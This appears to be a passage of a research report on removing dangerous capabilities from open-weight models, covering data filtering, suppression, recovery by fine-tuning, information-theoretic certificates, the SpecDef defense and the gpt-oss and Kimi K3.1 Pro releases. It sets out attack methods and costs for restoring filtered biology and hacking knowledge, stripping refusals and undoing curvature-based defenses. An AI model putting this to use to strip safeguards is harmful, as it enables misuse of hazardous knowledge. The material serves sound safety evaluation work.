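| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5× |
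| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2× |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | 20.4× |

The advantage of suppression grew from about 3 times at 113 million weights to 20 times at 1 billion, with little loss in general ability. But performance in biology fell somewhat more than with document filtering alone, and every model still reached the target. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that the budgets are small in absolute terms. The 2.09 million tokens are 0.01% of the model's pretraining data.

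How weak these defenses look also depends on when the attack is counted as complete. An attacked model that matched the unfiltered model on medical text was still worse at answering medical questions. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack well past that point, the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the model with document filtering alone. An attacker who wants correct answers may therefore need more training than the table suggests.

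The factor of 20 does not measure how much more knowledge was missing. The suppressed model was trained on medical documents that were withheld from the filtered model, though in a way meant to worsen its performance on them. It may contain less medical knowledge than the filtered model, or it may hold its knowledge in a form that is slow to build on. Glarou and Jaggi leave this question to future work. Their result is much stronger evidence that the suppressed model resists a particular attack than that it lacks the knowledge.

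### Steps, tokens, computing and money

O'Brien and colleagues' attack ran for 10,000 steps, compared with the several hundred that earlier defenses withstood, but each step used only 16 passages, for a total of about 160,000 counting repeats. The attack used ten times as many steps as a typical attack on TAR but only 2.5 times as many passages, and the passages may have differed in length between the two.

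Computing is a better unit because it also reflects the size of the model. A common approximation for training is

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

For the attack on the filtered 6.9-billion-weight model, this gives

6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 12.6 × 10¹⁸

or 12.6 exaFLOPs, an exaFLOP being 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Maiwald and colleagues assume that an H100 chip runs at 34% of its maximum speed, which is about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and costs $4 an hour. On those assumptions the attack takes a little over ten hours and costs about $42. Their own estimate, based on the running times that O'Brien and colleagues reported and a price of $5 an hour for a slightly newer chip, is about $50.

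The next table compares this attack with the others in the same units. The compute and cost figures for Glarou and Jaggi's models come from the formula and the $4 price.

| Model | What the attack restored | Tokens | ExaFLOPs | Cost of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion weights, filtered | Part of the biology score | 305 million | 12.6 | about $50 |
| Maiwald and colleagues, 3 billion weights, filtered | Prediction of viral proteins, in full | 0.8–1.3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 |
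| Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion weights, filtered | Prediction of medical text, in full | 0.10 million | 0.0006 | less than 1 cent |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion weights, filtered and suppressed | Prediction of medical text, in full | 2.09 million | 0.013 | about 4 cents |

The protein attack took between 3,000 and 5,000 steps, at most half as many as the attack on the biology models, but it cost as much or more because each step processed eight times as many tokens. Although suppression multiplied the attacker's work by 20, the computing still cost only a few cents.

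Maiwald and colleagues say the $50 attack is enough to reverse the filter in *Deep Ignorance*. That goes further than the original experiment, in which the filtered models had recovered only part of their score when the attack ended. Full recovery would presumably have cost more, though nobody knows how much. O'Brien and colleagues raise a similar objection to their own result, noting that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment and expertise to run thousands, and that the extra steps cost very little.

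These prices are for one successful run on a small model. They exclude failed attempts, the search for good settings and data collection. If the same 305 million tokens were enough for a model with 100 times as many weights, the cost by the same formula would be about $5,000. Models of different sizes may also need different numbers of tokens. In the protein study, full recovery took at most 0.44 exaFLOPs at 150 million weights, at least 4.1 at 650 million and at least 14 at 3 billion. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models, but no experiment has tested this yet.

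### Whether data and skill are the real obstacle

O'Brien and colleagues reply that good data may be much harder to get than computing power. Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 on WMDP and its datasets, and text about actual weapons would be harder to assemble than a deliberately harmless substitute. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help, which would make the $50 a small part of the total.

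This is a serious argument, but the $200,000 is a poor guide to how hard the obstacle is to overcome. That money also paid for specialists to write and check thousands of test questions, which an attacker doesn't need. Filtering removes documents from a training set, but they stay on the web. If the dangerous information is secret or was never written down, an attacker will struggle to find it, but an unfiltered model would have had little chance to learn it either. Getting the data is most likely to be an obstacle when the relevant facts are public but scattered across many documents, because pretraining collects them automatically and an attacker would have to search for them.

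Protein data is easy to find because researchers keep most viral sequences in public databases, so Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding data out of their estimate. In the work on Evo 2, sequences from only 110 viruses were enough for a partial recovery. However, when the protein study filtered out some families of viruses, the losses were mostly confined to those families, and the models did not readily make up for them with what they had learned from the rest. Maiwald and colleagues take this as a reason to control access to the most dangerous sequences.

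Lack of skill is a weaker barrier than it used to be. GovAI, an AI policy research organization, notes that fine-tuning such models has historically taken time and expertise. Coding agents can now do more of this work. O'Brien (2026), lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, writes that AI agents run his experiments around the clock and help him enormously, even though he knows how to program. He now believes filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models and worries that his paper "painted a too rosy picture of data filtering".

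None of these experiments measured what it would cost an attacker to assemble suitable data. A developer who relies on that cost should therefore report an estimate and explain how they arrived at it.

### The strength of the resulting claims

On the five-level scale, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models reach level 1 on the test that scores each answer separately. Anthropic's filtered model does not, because its 30.8% score is clearly above chance. At level 2, the filtered biology models withstood automated searches for hostile prompts fairly well, but showing a model 16 sample questions with answers worked better against the filtered models than against those with circuit breaking. A claim of removal also has to exclude prompts that contain the missing information.

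The design has added most at Level 3. A suitable claim would be: "After fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology papers, at a computing cost of about $50, the filtered models still scored well below an otherwise similar model trained on unfiltered data." The comparison with the unfiltered model makes this claim more informative than the step counts reported for earlier defenses. The claim doesn't extend to other kinds of fine-tuning data. In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues also challenged the inference that slow relearning means the information is missing.

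Filtering also provides better evidence for level 4 than any treatment of a finished model, because a developer can point to documents the model was never trained on. But a model may infer some of their content from the remaining data. A blog post by Princeton University's technology policy center, *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, reports that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of biological models despite filtering. It draws on *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), which introduced a set of tests for such models.

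The protein study shows that such a recovery is difficult to interpret. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model only on laboratory data about mutations in non-viral proteins. Its score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the original gap to the unfiltered model. In a treated model, a gain like this from harmless data would look like hidden knowledge coming back. But this model had never trained on viral proteins, so it must have improved by applying what it learned about other proteins. The unfiltered model also improved with the same fine-tuning and stayed 0.091 ahead.

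No filtered model reaches level 5, because a user can put the missing text in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* played down this problem in a footnote, arguing that a person with a search tool could read the same text without the model. O'Brien has since withdrawn that argument. He says he was thinking too much about the chatbots of the time, and that agents now give substantial help even to people who already have the information and know how to use it.

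## What a mathematical proof of removal would guarantee

Every experiment so far has tested removal by trying to undo it. When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed, so researchers have asked whether they could prove that a capability is gone. A proof requires an exact definition of removal, and they have mostly used one from information theory.

### Removal as zero mutual information

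Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y, in bits, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows X, then

I(X, Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and writes the result on a card. An observer has one bit of uncertainty about the toss before reading the card and none afterwards, so the card carries one bit of information about the toss. A blank card carries zero bits about it, no matter how skillfully anyone examines the card.

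Deeb and Roger apply this idea to a model's weights. Their example is the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948, but one can imagine a world in which it was 1949 and the training text said so. If an unlearning process has fully removed the fact, the treated weights should not differ predictably between the two worlds, though they may differ by chance because training is partly random. With θ for the weights after training, U for the unlearning process and Y for the answer, full removal means

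I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Such a proof would guarantee that an attacker could do no better than guess the year, whatever prompts, probes or fine-tuning they used, unless they brought in information about it from elsewhere.

The definition only works for questions that are practically impossible to guess, as Deeb and Roger point out. Anyone who knows what the organization is can rule out a founding date a million years ago. A capable model can probably infer a good deal of dangerous biology in the same way, and the definition sets no clear standard for knowledge that can be inferred.

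Developers also can't directly measure the mutual information between a model's weights and a fact learned in pretraining. Mutual information is defined over many possible training runs, but a developer has one set of weights, from a world where the answer was 1948. Deeb and Roger therefore use accuracy after retraining on other facts as a stand-in. High accuracy shows that the weights contain at least a certain amount of information. For example, if a question has two equally likely answers and an attacker can get such questions right 90% of the time, the weights must contain at least 0.53 bits about the answer, out of a possible 1 bit. Low accuracy doesn't prove that the weights contain little information, because a better attack might recover more, so Deeb and Roger conclude only that the information is then "probably low".

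### Zero information with fast recovery

In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues asked whether a proof of zero information would also guarantee tamper resistance. They measure resistance by recovery time, the number of fine-tuning updates an attacker needs:

τ = the smallest t for which L(θ_t) ≤ ε

Here θ_t stands for the weights after t updates, L is the average prediction error on the attacker's data, and ε is the threshold at which the attack counts as successful. A certificate would be a guaranteed minimum for τ, calculated from some property of the released model. The paper proves that mutual information alone can't provide a useful minimum.

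The proof uses a model with a single weight, a. The input X is either +1 or −1, the right answer is X, and the model outputs aX. The developer releases the model with a = 0, so its output is zero for every input and contains no information about the answer. The attacker's loss is ½(a − 1)², which has a slope of −1 at a = 0. One update with a step size of 1 therefore moves a to 1 and brings the loss to zero.

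A model with two weights, a and b, and output abX gives zero for every input when (a, b) is either (0, 1) or (0, 0). One update again restores the right answer from (0, 1), but at (0, 0) the slope is zero in both directions, so this kind of fine-tuning never changes anything. An unlearning method that aims only for an uninformative output could end at either setting.

Similarly, many different sets of weights in a large network compute exactly the same function but learn at different speeds. Converting between them neither adds nor removes information, so a certificate based only on mutual information would have to guarantee the same minimum recovery time for all of them. That minimum could not exceed the recovery time of the fastest set.

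Rosati and colleagues also built an example on Pythia-160M, a small language model. They added a classifier for news topics and set its final representation to zero for every article. When they trained part of the classifier, its accuracy typically passed 70% after a single update. The zeroed representation contained no information about the topics, but the language model underneath still produced signals useful for sorting articles by topic. A claim of zero information therefore has to specify which part of the model it covers.

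None of this contradicts Deeb and Roger's guarantee, because the attacker's data in these examples contain the answers. A proof of zero information would protect a fact that attackers can't find anywhere else. If the fact is published, attackers would have to supply it themselves, and the proof would not limit how quickly the model learns it.

### Full information with slow recovery

A model can also keep all the information about a training item and still be slow to recover it. The paper's example has one weight, θ, which is also the model's output. It starts at 0 and trains on T items in turn. One item has the dangerous label Y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and all the others have the label 0. Each item moves θ a fraction η of the way toward its label. If the dangerous item is at position i, counting from zero, the final weight is

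θ = c · Y, where c = η(1 − η)^(T − i − 1)

The dangerous item moves the weight θ to ηY, and each later item multiplies θ by 1 − η. But the sign of θ still reveals Y, so the weight carries one full bit wherever the item came in the sequence.

The attacker then fine-tunes on the dangerous item, and each update moves θ a fraction γ of the remaining distance toward Y. After s updates the loss is

½(1 − c)² · (1 − γ)^(2s)

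The table works this out for invented values: ten training items, η = 0.5, γ = 0.1 and a success threshold of 0.01.

| Dangerous item | Final weight | Information about Y | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last of the ten | 0.5 · Y | 1 bit | 12 updates |
| First of the ten | 0.001 · Y | 1 bit | 19 updates |
| Left out | 0 | 0 bits | 19 updates |

The model that saw the item first takes as long to recover as the model that never saw it, so an evaluator who timed only the recovery could not tell the two apart.

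Rosati and colleagues tested whether order matters in Pythia-160M by moving a fixed block of training to different points in a longer run. Recovery tended to be faster when the block came later. They did not measure mutual information in these models, so the experiment supports the argument's claim about order but not its claim about equal information.

### The test on the *Deep Ignorance* models

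The paper's most contentious experiment uses the unfiltered and the most strictly filtered of the models that O'Brien's group released. Rosati and colleagues split the 1,273 WMDP biology questions into 1,173 for training and 100 for testing. They fine-tuned all the weights for 293 updates of four questions each, about one pass through the training questions. They did this three times for each model, changing only the order of the questions.

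They attacked each model in its released form and in a rewritten form that gives the same outputs. They chose the rewriting to slow the attack on the unfiltered model and speed up the attack on the filtered one. The table shows the average accuracy in percent at the end of the attack, with the standard deviation over the three runs. The last column gives the median number of updates before accuracy on the training questions first reached 60%.

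| Model | Training questions | Held-out questions | Updates to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9 ± 1.8 | 60.0 ± 2.2 | 125 |
| Unfiltered, slowed | 61.5 ± 7.6 | 42.7 ± 5.4 | 225 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5 ± 5.0 | 45.3 ± 4.1 | 150 |
| Filtered, sped up | 69.3 ± 4.4 | 54.0 ± 5.0 | 125 |

The sped-up filtered model catches up with the unfiltered one on the training questions but remains six points behind on the held-out questions, where the rewriting closed 8.7 points of a 14.7-point gap. The held-out score is more relevant because the attacker already has the answers to the training questions. With only 100 held-out questions, though, a six-point gap could be due to chance. The researchers also checked accuracy only every 25 updates, so the original difference between 125 and 150 updates is just one interval between checks.

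The experiment did not include a sped-up version of the unfiltered model. An attacker could rewrite either model, so the fair comparison is between the fastest form of each. An earlier paper, *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), used a different rewriting that cut the steps needed to reach 60% on WMDP biology from 100 to 20 for a Llama model with no defense. If the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model speeds up too, filtering might keep some of its advantage.

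The slowed model's result is also hard to interpret. It scored 42.7% on held-out questions at the end of fine-tuning, while O'Brien and colleagues had measured 52.8% for the unfiltered model on the full set before any attack. The two groups' prompts may have differed, but the fine-tuning seems to have made the model worse at questions it had not seen. An attacker would probably notice this and try another learning rate, but the experiment used the same one throughout.

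Rosati and colleagues did try several learning rates in an experiment on BERT-Tiny, a very small language model. They first trained it to suppress two news topics. Rewriting the treated model then cut its best recovery time from 280 updates to 25. This is cleaner evidence that the form of the weights matters, though it comes from one run.

The paper draws two conclusions of quite different strength from the *Deep Ignorance* test. Its introduction calls the original tamper resistance "simply artifacts of the parameterization chosen to represent the model" and suggests that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance. A later section limits the conclusion to "these runs and budget", which is all the data support. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models with 305 million tokens of biology text, and nobody has repeated that attack on the rewritten models. The new experiment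 also doesn't explain why fine-tuning on Wikipedia revived the biology scores of models with circuit breaking but not those of the filtered models.

All the October results on these two models come from plain gradient descent, which applies one learning rate to every weight. Most people fine-tune with optimizers such as AdamW, which adjusts the step for each weight, and the October paper acknowledges that these would need a separate theoretical analysis. The February paper did fine-tune the filtered model with AdamW. At one learning rate, the model reached only 47.6% on WMDP biology after 510 steps, but at three times that rate it passed 60% after an average of 126 steps. With larger batches, the lower rate also got it past 60%, in around 200 steps. The paper gives no matching figures for the unfiltered model, so these results show that the filtered model is vulnerable but not how much filtering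 helped.

O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have replied publicly, but they had invited this kind of test. On the model page *deep ignorance unfiltered*, they encourage others to look for situations where filtering is "less tamper-resistant than our experiments suggest".

### The limits of slowing an attacker down

If the absence of information can't guarantee slow recovery, a developer might try to slow the learning itself. In the February paper, Rosati and colleagues first tested whether any existing method does this reliably. They fine-tuned models built with ten earlier defenses, including the filtered *Deep Ignorance* model, on 1,020 WMDP biology questions for up to 510 steps, with up to five learning rates and three runs at each. For some of the models, the table shows the average number of steps needed to reach 60% accuracy on held-out questions, or the final accuracy if the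 model did not reach 60%.

| Model | Lowest learning rate | Highest learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, no defense | 93 steps | 10 steps |
| ELM | 120 steps | 20 steps |
| RMU | not reached (55.8%) | 23 steps |
| RepNoise | not reached (46.8%) | 33 steps |
| NPO | not reached (50.6%) | 46 steps |
| TAR | not reached (30.7%) | 66 steps |

An evaluator who tried only the lowest rate would report that TAR had withstood 510 steps and stayed near chance. At the highest rate, all ten defenses failed. The filtered model lasted longest, at 126 steps, but its base model differs from the others', so the comparison is only approximate.

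The researchers then designed a defense, SpecDef, whose effect they could analyze mathematically. It relies on curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights change. Where curvature is high, an optimizer must take small steps or it will overshoot. If L is the highest curvature, the standard safe step size is about 1/L. SpecDef rewrites the weights so that L becomes very large while the model's outputs stay practically the same. At strong settings, every attack in the same sweep wrecked the model before reaching 60%. The defense itself changed the MMLU score by less than one point.

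However, the paper also proves that an attacker who knows about the defense can undo it. SpecDef works by inflating certain values in the weights. If the largest of these is M, an attacker who makes the network k times as deep can reduce it to

M^(1/k)

A value of one billion falls to about 178 when k = 4. The work an attacker must do therefore grows much more slowly than the strength of the defense. In a test with one defended layer, the attacker needed one extra layer to undo a setting of 100,000 and three to undo a setting of one billion. In another test, the researchers defended nearly all of a 360-million-weight model. Undoing the strongest setting increased the model's size to about 5 billion weights and the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

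The proof covers defenses that work by raising curvature, under some standard assumptions about the network. The earlier defenses in the sweep did not work this way, so the experiments ruled them out, not the proof. The proof also doesn't cover facts that a model never learned, since restoring the model's normal learning speed doesn't supply them.

Rosati and colleagues conclude that such methods are useful for safety but not for security. They can prevent a customer from accidentally removing a safeguard, but they can't guarantee protection against a skilled attacker with enough computing power. SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which is one of the main reasons people download open-weight models.

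*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026) finds another problem with relying on curvature. Harmful fine-tuning can progress quickly when the loss is steep near the released weights, even if the condition number, which compares the highest curvature with the lowest, is very large. A defense therefore has to control both steepness and curvature. The paper also argues that a realistic test must let attackers choose their own training settings within a budget.

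### What a certificate would have to state

A useful certificate would be a number B for which one could prove

B ≤ cost(A)

for every attack A in a stated family that restores the capability and leaves the model useful. The family has to include the weights an attacker may train, the data, the optimizers and the range of learning rates. It also has to include rewriting the model beforehand, unless the developer can show that attackers have no practical way to do it.

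Total computing measures an attacker's effort better than the number of updates does, because the October definition starts counting only after any rewriting, and enlarging the model means each update takes more computing. If the proof involves chance, the certificate must also specify whether the minimum holds for every model the method produces, for the average one, or with a stated probability.

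The condition about usefulness also needs a numerical limit. In the February sweep, an attack counted as a failure if it doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text. But an attacker who only needs answers about one subject might accept more damage. A stricter limit also makes any defense look stronger.

Developers also need to check that the property they measure can support the guarantee. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, examined a flatness measure that researchers had used to certify how robust a model's predictions are. The measure can grow without limit while the predictions stay the same. In one example, the certificate's formula underestimated an increase in loss by a factor of more than 210. The paper is about robustness in general rather than capability removal. Mutual information has the opposite fault, because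 it stays the same when rewriting the weights changes the recovery time.

None of the defenses discussed so far has such a certificate. The October paper proves a maximum recovery time, which is the number of updates that will be enough for an attacker under certain conditions. A defender needs a minimum, which would require proving a limit on the progress of every allowed attack at every step, even as fine-tuning changes the curvature. Xiao and colleagues, whose MCU method did well in retraining tests, base their theory on a simplified linear model of training and leave a more exact treatment open. They warn that practitioners may "over-trust unlearning as a complete safety guarantee".

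Developers can still report the measured effort of an attack in the same form. For example, Glarou and Jaggi reported how many fine-tuning tokens it took to undo their defense at different strengths, and how much other knowledge the model kept at each. Their token counts apply to the attacks they ran, and a more efficient attack would need fewer tokens.

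## What developers' model cards claim and disclose

A company about to release a large model describes its safety work in a model card, sometimes with a technical paper or a launch post. Readers have to judge from these documents what the company removed and whether that made any difference. The company usually has only one version of the model, a launch date and reasons to keep its training data private, whereas researchers who study removal can train as many versions of a small model as their experiment needs.

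OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025 after extensively trying to fine-tune it for harmful uses, but the company had no matching model trained without the data filter for comparison. In 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI removed hacking-related training data from its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro and compared the result with a version trained with that data. Published accounts of its tests mention no attempt to restore the capability by fine-tuning.

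### What OpenAI took out of gpt-oss

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has two sentences on filtering. In one, OpenAI says it reused filters from GPT-4o, an earlier model, to filter the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". In the other, it says it filtered out "certain harmful data" on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. The card does not give the number of documents removed or the filters' error rate.

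*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's companion paper, reports that the company also reduced several biology-related datasets "by a factor of approximately two". This reduction was separate from the filter that dropped documents OpenAI judged hazardous.

OpenAI justifies releasing the weights by claiming that the model would stay below the company's danger threshold even after a capable attacker had fine-tuned it. This could be true even if nothing had been removed from the model, and OpenAI does not claim that either change left the model without knowledge of dangerous biology.

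### Fine-tuning the model for harm

The threshold comes from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. A model reaches "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without it.

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the ability to train a comparable model from scratch. Even $1 million would be 20,000 times the $50 spent on computing for the attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models. The millions-of-dollars budget is OpenAI's assumption about the attacker, and its own runs may have cost a different amount.

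The attack used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. In one stage, OpenAI rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming general ability. OpenAI then trained the model further to try to improve its skill in biology, using specialist questions and a web browser, or in cybersecurity, using practice hacking challenges. All the training ran on the software OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models.

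The biology test comes closer to level 5 of the removal scale than the retraining tests of unlearned models do, because the model could use the browser to search for what it did not know. But no novices took part, so the test measured what the model could answer, not what a person could do with the answers.

OpenAI attacked only the larger model. The paper's results come from a near-final checkpoint and the card's from the released version, so their scores are not exactly comparable.

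### What the tests measured

The table compares the fine-tuned model with human experts on the card's five biology tests. It only outlines each test, and the expert score for the long written answers comes from Wallace and colleagues.

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on biological threats | about 20% | Above |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | Between the two |
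| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | Above |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | Below both |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |

The model therefore did better than at least one expert baseline on three of the five tests. OpenAI's conclusion that it remained below High depends mostly on the two protocol tests and on the model's inability to process images, which limits its use in a laboratory. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and agreed.

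This would be a good argument if most novices failed because they couldn't find mistakes in laboratory work. That is plausible, but OpenAI mostly assumes it in the card rather than demonstrating it. The expert scores also need careful reading, because OpenAI calls 54% the experts' consensus score in the card, while Wallace and colleagues call the same figure the 80th percentile.

In cybersecurity, fine-tuning improved the model's score on professional-level hacking challenges by an amount within the margin of error, and neither version solved any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Wallace and colleagues traced most failures to general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and trouble with tools. A low score of this kind is weak evidence that a model lacks hacking knowledge, and the score could rise quickly if the model became a better agent without learning more about hacking.

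OpenAI also argued that the release would add little to what people could already download. On most biology tests, at least one of three other open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) scored close to gpt-oss before OpenAI fine-tuned it for harm. The fine-tuned version was generally the strongest, but OpenAI had not fine-tuned the other models this way or given them the same tools, so the comparison probably understates their abilities.

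Wallace and colleagues point out a weakness in this kind of argument. A series of releases can reach a dangerous level of capability even if each is only slightly more capable than the last. They recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well as added risk.

### What outsiders reviewed

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review the fine-tuning method: METR, which evaluates AI models; SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks; and the researcher Daniel Kang. They received an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the data and methods, and had a one-hour session with OpenAI's researchers.

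The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked as highly urgent. For instance, it added training data on protocol errors and wrote the test with unpublished protocols because models might have seen the published ones in training.

One of the urgent recommendations that OpenAI rejected was to drop the published-protocol test from its threshold. The reviewer argued that the test covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that the test "provided a unique safety signal" and that removing it would leave a major gap. The test is one of the two on which the conclusion most depends, and readers would not know that a reviewer had questioned it if OpenAI had not published the disagreement.

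SecureBio also tested the fine-tuned model. Wallace and colleagues report that, on average across four of SecureBio's automated tests, the model did about as well as OpenAI's o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. In the card, OpenAI describes the model as below o3 "in overall reliability and depth". Both statements may be accurate, because the card's description also covers longer design tasks and manual testing, but the card alone suggests a larger gap between the model and o3 than the paper alone does.

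All this outside work concerned the attack and the model's abilities. None of the recommendations that OpenAI lists is about the data filter.

### Whether the filter had any effect

The only evidence on the filter comes from a comparison with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model that performs about as well as gpt-oss on general tests. OpenAI had not filtered o4-mini's biology data in the same way, so Wallace and colleagues expected o4-mini to do better on biology. After they trained away its refusals with the same data they had used for gpt-oss, the two models scored about the same on biology.

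Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, read this as a case in which filtering was ineffective. They suggest that success may depend on the details of the filter, since other experiments, including *Deep Ignorance*, had found large effects. They add that such comparisons are difficult because model cards often omit how much data the developer removed and how much compute the filtering took.

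The result counts against any claim that OpenAI's data changes removed much biological ability, but it is weaker evidence about the hazard filter than Casper and colleagues' summary implies. Wallace and colleagues say only that o4-mini had not had the same reduction in biology data. If o4-mini's training data also went through the hazard filter, the comparison tests only the effect of halving ordinary biology text.

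Halving would be a weak way to remove knowledge in any case. Suppose a fact appears in five documents, and a developer drops each document with a probability of one half. The chance that all five disappear is

(1/2)⁵ = 1/32 ≈ 3%

The model could still learn the fact in the other 97% of cases. O'Brien's group, by contrast, tried to remove every document on the subject.

The two OpenAI models also differ in ways other than their biology data, and a difference in size, architecture or later training could hide an effect of the filter. Only a second gpt-oss, trained on the unfiltered data, would isolate that effect. Training the larger model took 2.1 million H100 hours, which would cost about $8.4 million at the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assumed. A smaller pair of models would cost less and would still show whether the filter worked at that size.

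Wallace and colleagues also infer from the comparison that an attacker may gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text, since the missing data made so little difference. They did not test this, and they list restoring the filtered documents as one thing that might have strengthened their attack. Their fine-tuning test gives useful evidence about how dangerous the model could become, but it omits the most direct attack on a filter.

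### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the missing hacking data

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that the company had reduced the model's "cyber-offensive capabilities". Moonshot released the weights about two weeks later, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what Moonshot did. As the company scaled up its later training, it noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws, though nobody had set out to teach it this. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the reinforcement learning tasks and in the data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final tuning. For the open-weight release, it removed the security material from both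 and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot then measured the effect with a private test. The model received the source code and compiled version of software such as the Linux kernel, along with a short hint, and had to exploit a recently disclosed flaw in it. A task counted as solved if the model succeeded within three attempts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives the scores for two other models.

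| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security data | 90.5% |

The new model solves more than twice as many tasks as the old one, though a reader who saw only the headline might conclude that it is worse at hacking. The version with the security data gained 57.2 points over K3. Removing the data took away 9.5 of those points, about a sixth of the gain.

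The loss may also be smaller than it looks. All four scores are what a model would get by solving a whole number of tasks out of 21, namely 7, 17, 18 and 19. If the test had 21 tasks, the removal cost the model two of them. Treating the two versions' results as independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.905 × 0.095 / 21 + 0.810 × 0.190 / 21) ≈ 0.107

or 10.7 points, slightly more than the difference itself. A larger test, of 42 tasks for example, would fit the scores too and would make the result somewhat firmer. Moonshot would need to publish the number of tasks, and preferably several runs of each version, before anyone could tell whether the removal had a real effect.

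The test may also have been too easy to show the full effect, because the version with the security data solved nearly everything.

Even so, Moonshot, unlike OpenAI, compared the released model with a version of the same model that had kept the data. Maier calls the comparison rare and worth having. Its weakness is that it covers little of the model's training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a "post-trained version of Kimi K3", so it presumably retained whatever K3 learned about security in pretraining. Nobody outside the company can tell how much that was. NVIDIA notes on its page for K3 that Moonshot's card does not disclose the pretraining datasets or how the company collected and labeled them.

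Neither Constantin nor Maier mentions a fine-tuning test. Moonshot may have run one without publishing it, but there is no public evidence of how much training would restore the missing 9.5 points. The answer hardly matters for most attackers, because a model that solves 81% of such tasks is already useful to them.

Moonshot's argument for release, like part of OpenAI's, depends on what other models can do. According to Constantin, the company did not want to extend what freely available models can do. The removal achieved this on Moonshot's own test, where the version with the security data would have beaten DeepSeek's open model and the released version does not. But if the test had 21 tasks, the released version trails DeepSeek's model by only one. Maier reports that Moonshot also said that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that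 open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

Wallace and colleagues' warning about small steps also applies here. Requiring each open model to stay behind the best closed one affects the order in which capabilities spread but does not limit how dangerous an open model may become.

### The two releases on the scale of claims

The table sets out what the two companies disclosed.

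| | gpt-oss-120b | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the removed data | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards | Computer security |
| Stage of training | Pretraining | Mid-training and reinforcement learning |
| Amount removed | About half of several biology datasets; no figure for the hazard filter | No figure in published accounts |
| Comparison model | o4-mini, a different model | The same model trained with the data |
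| Measured effect of the removal | No substantial difference | 81.0% instead of 90.5% |
| Fine-tuning test before release | Yes, for an attacker with millions of dollars | None in published accounts |

Neither model reaches level 1, which is a score near chance. K3.1 Pro solves most of the tasks, and gpt-oss does as well on biology as a model trained with more of the biology data. The evidence supports at most a claim of modest reduction for K3.1 Pro, and does not support even that claim for gpt-oss.

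OpenAI's fine-tuning result has the form of a level 3 claim, since it states an attacker, a budget and an outcome. It puts an upper limit on the model's total ability after an attack. A developer can honestly make such a claim about a model with no filtering if the model is weak enough, and the claim will stop being true as models improve. To claim removal, a developer would have to show that the model does worse than it would have if trained on the data that was filtered out.

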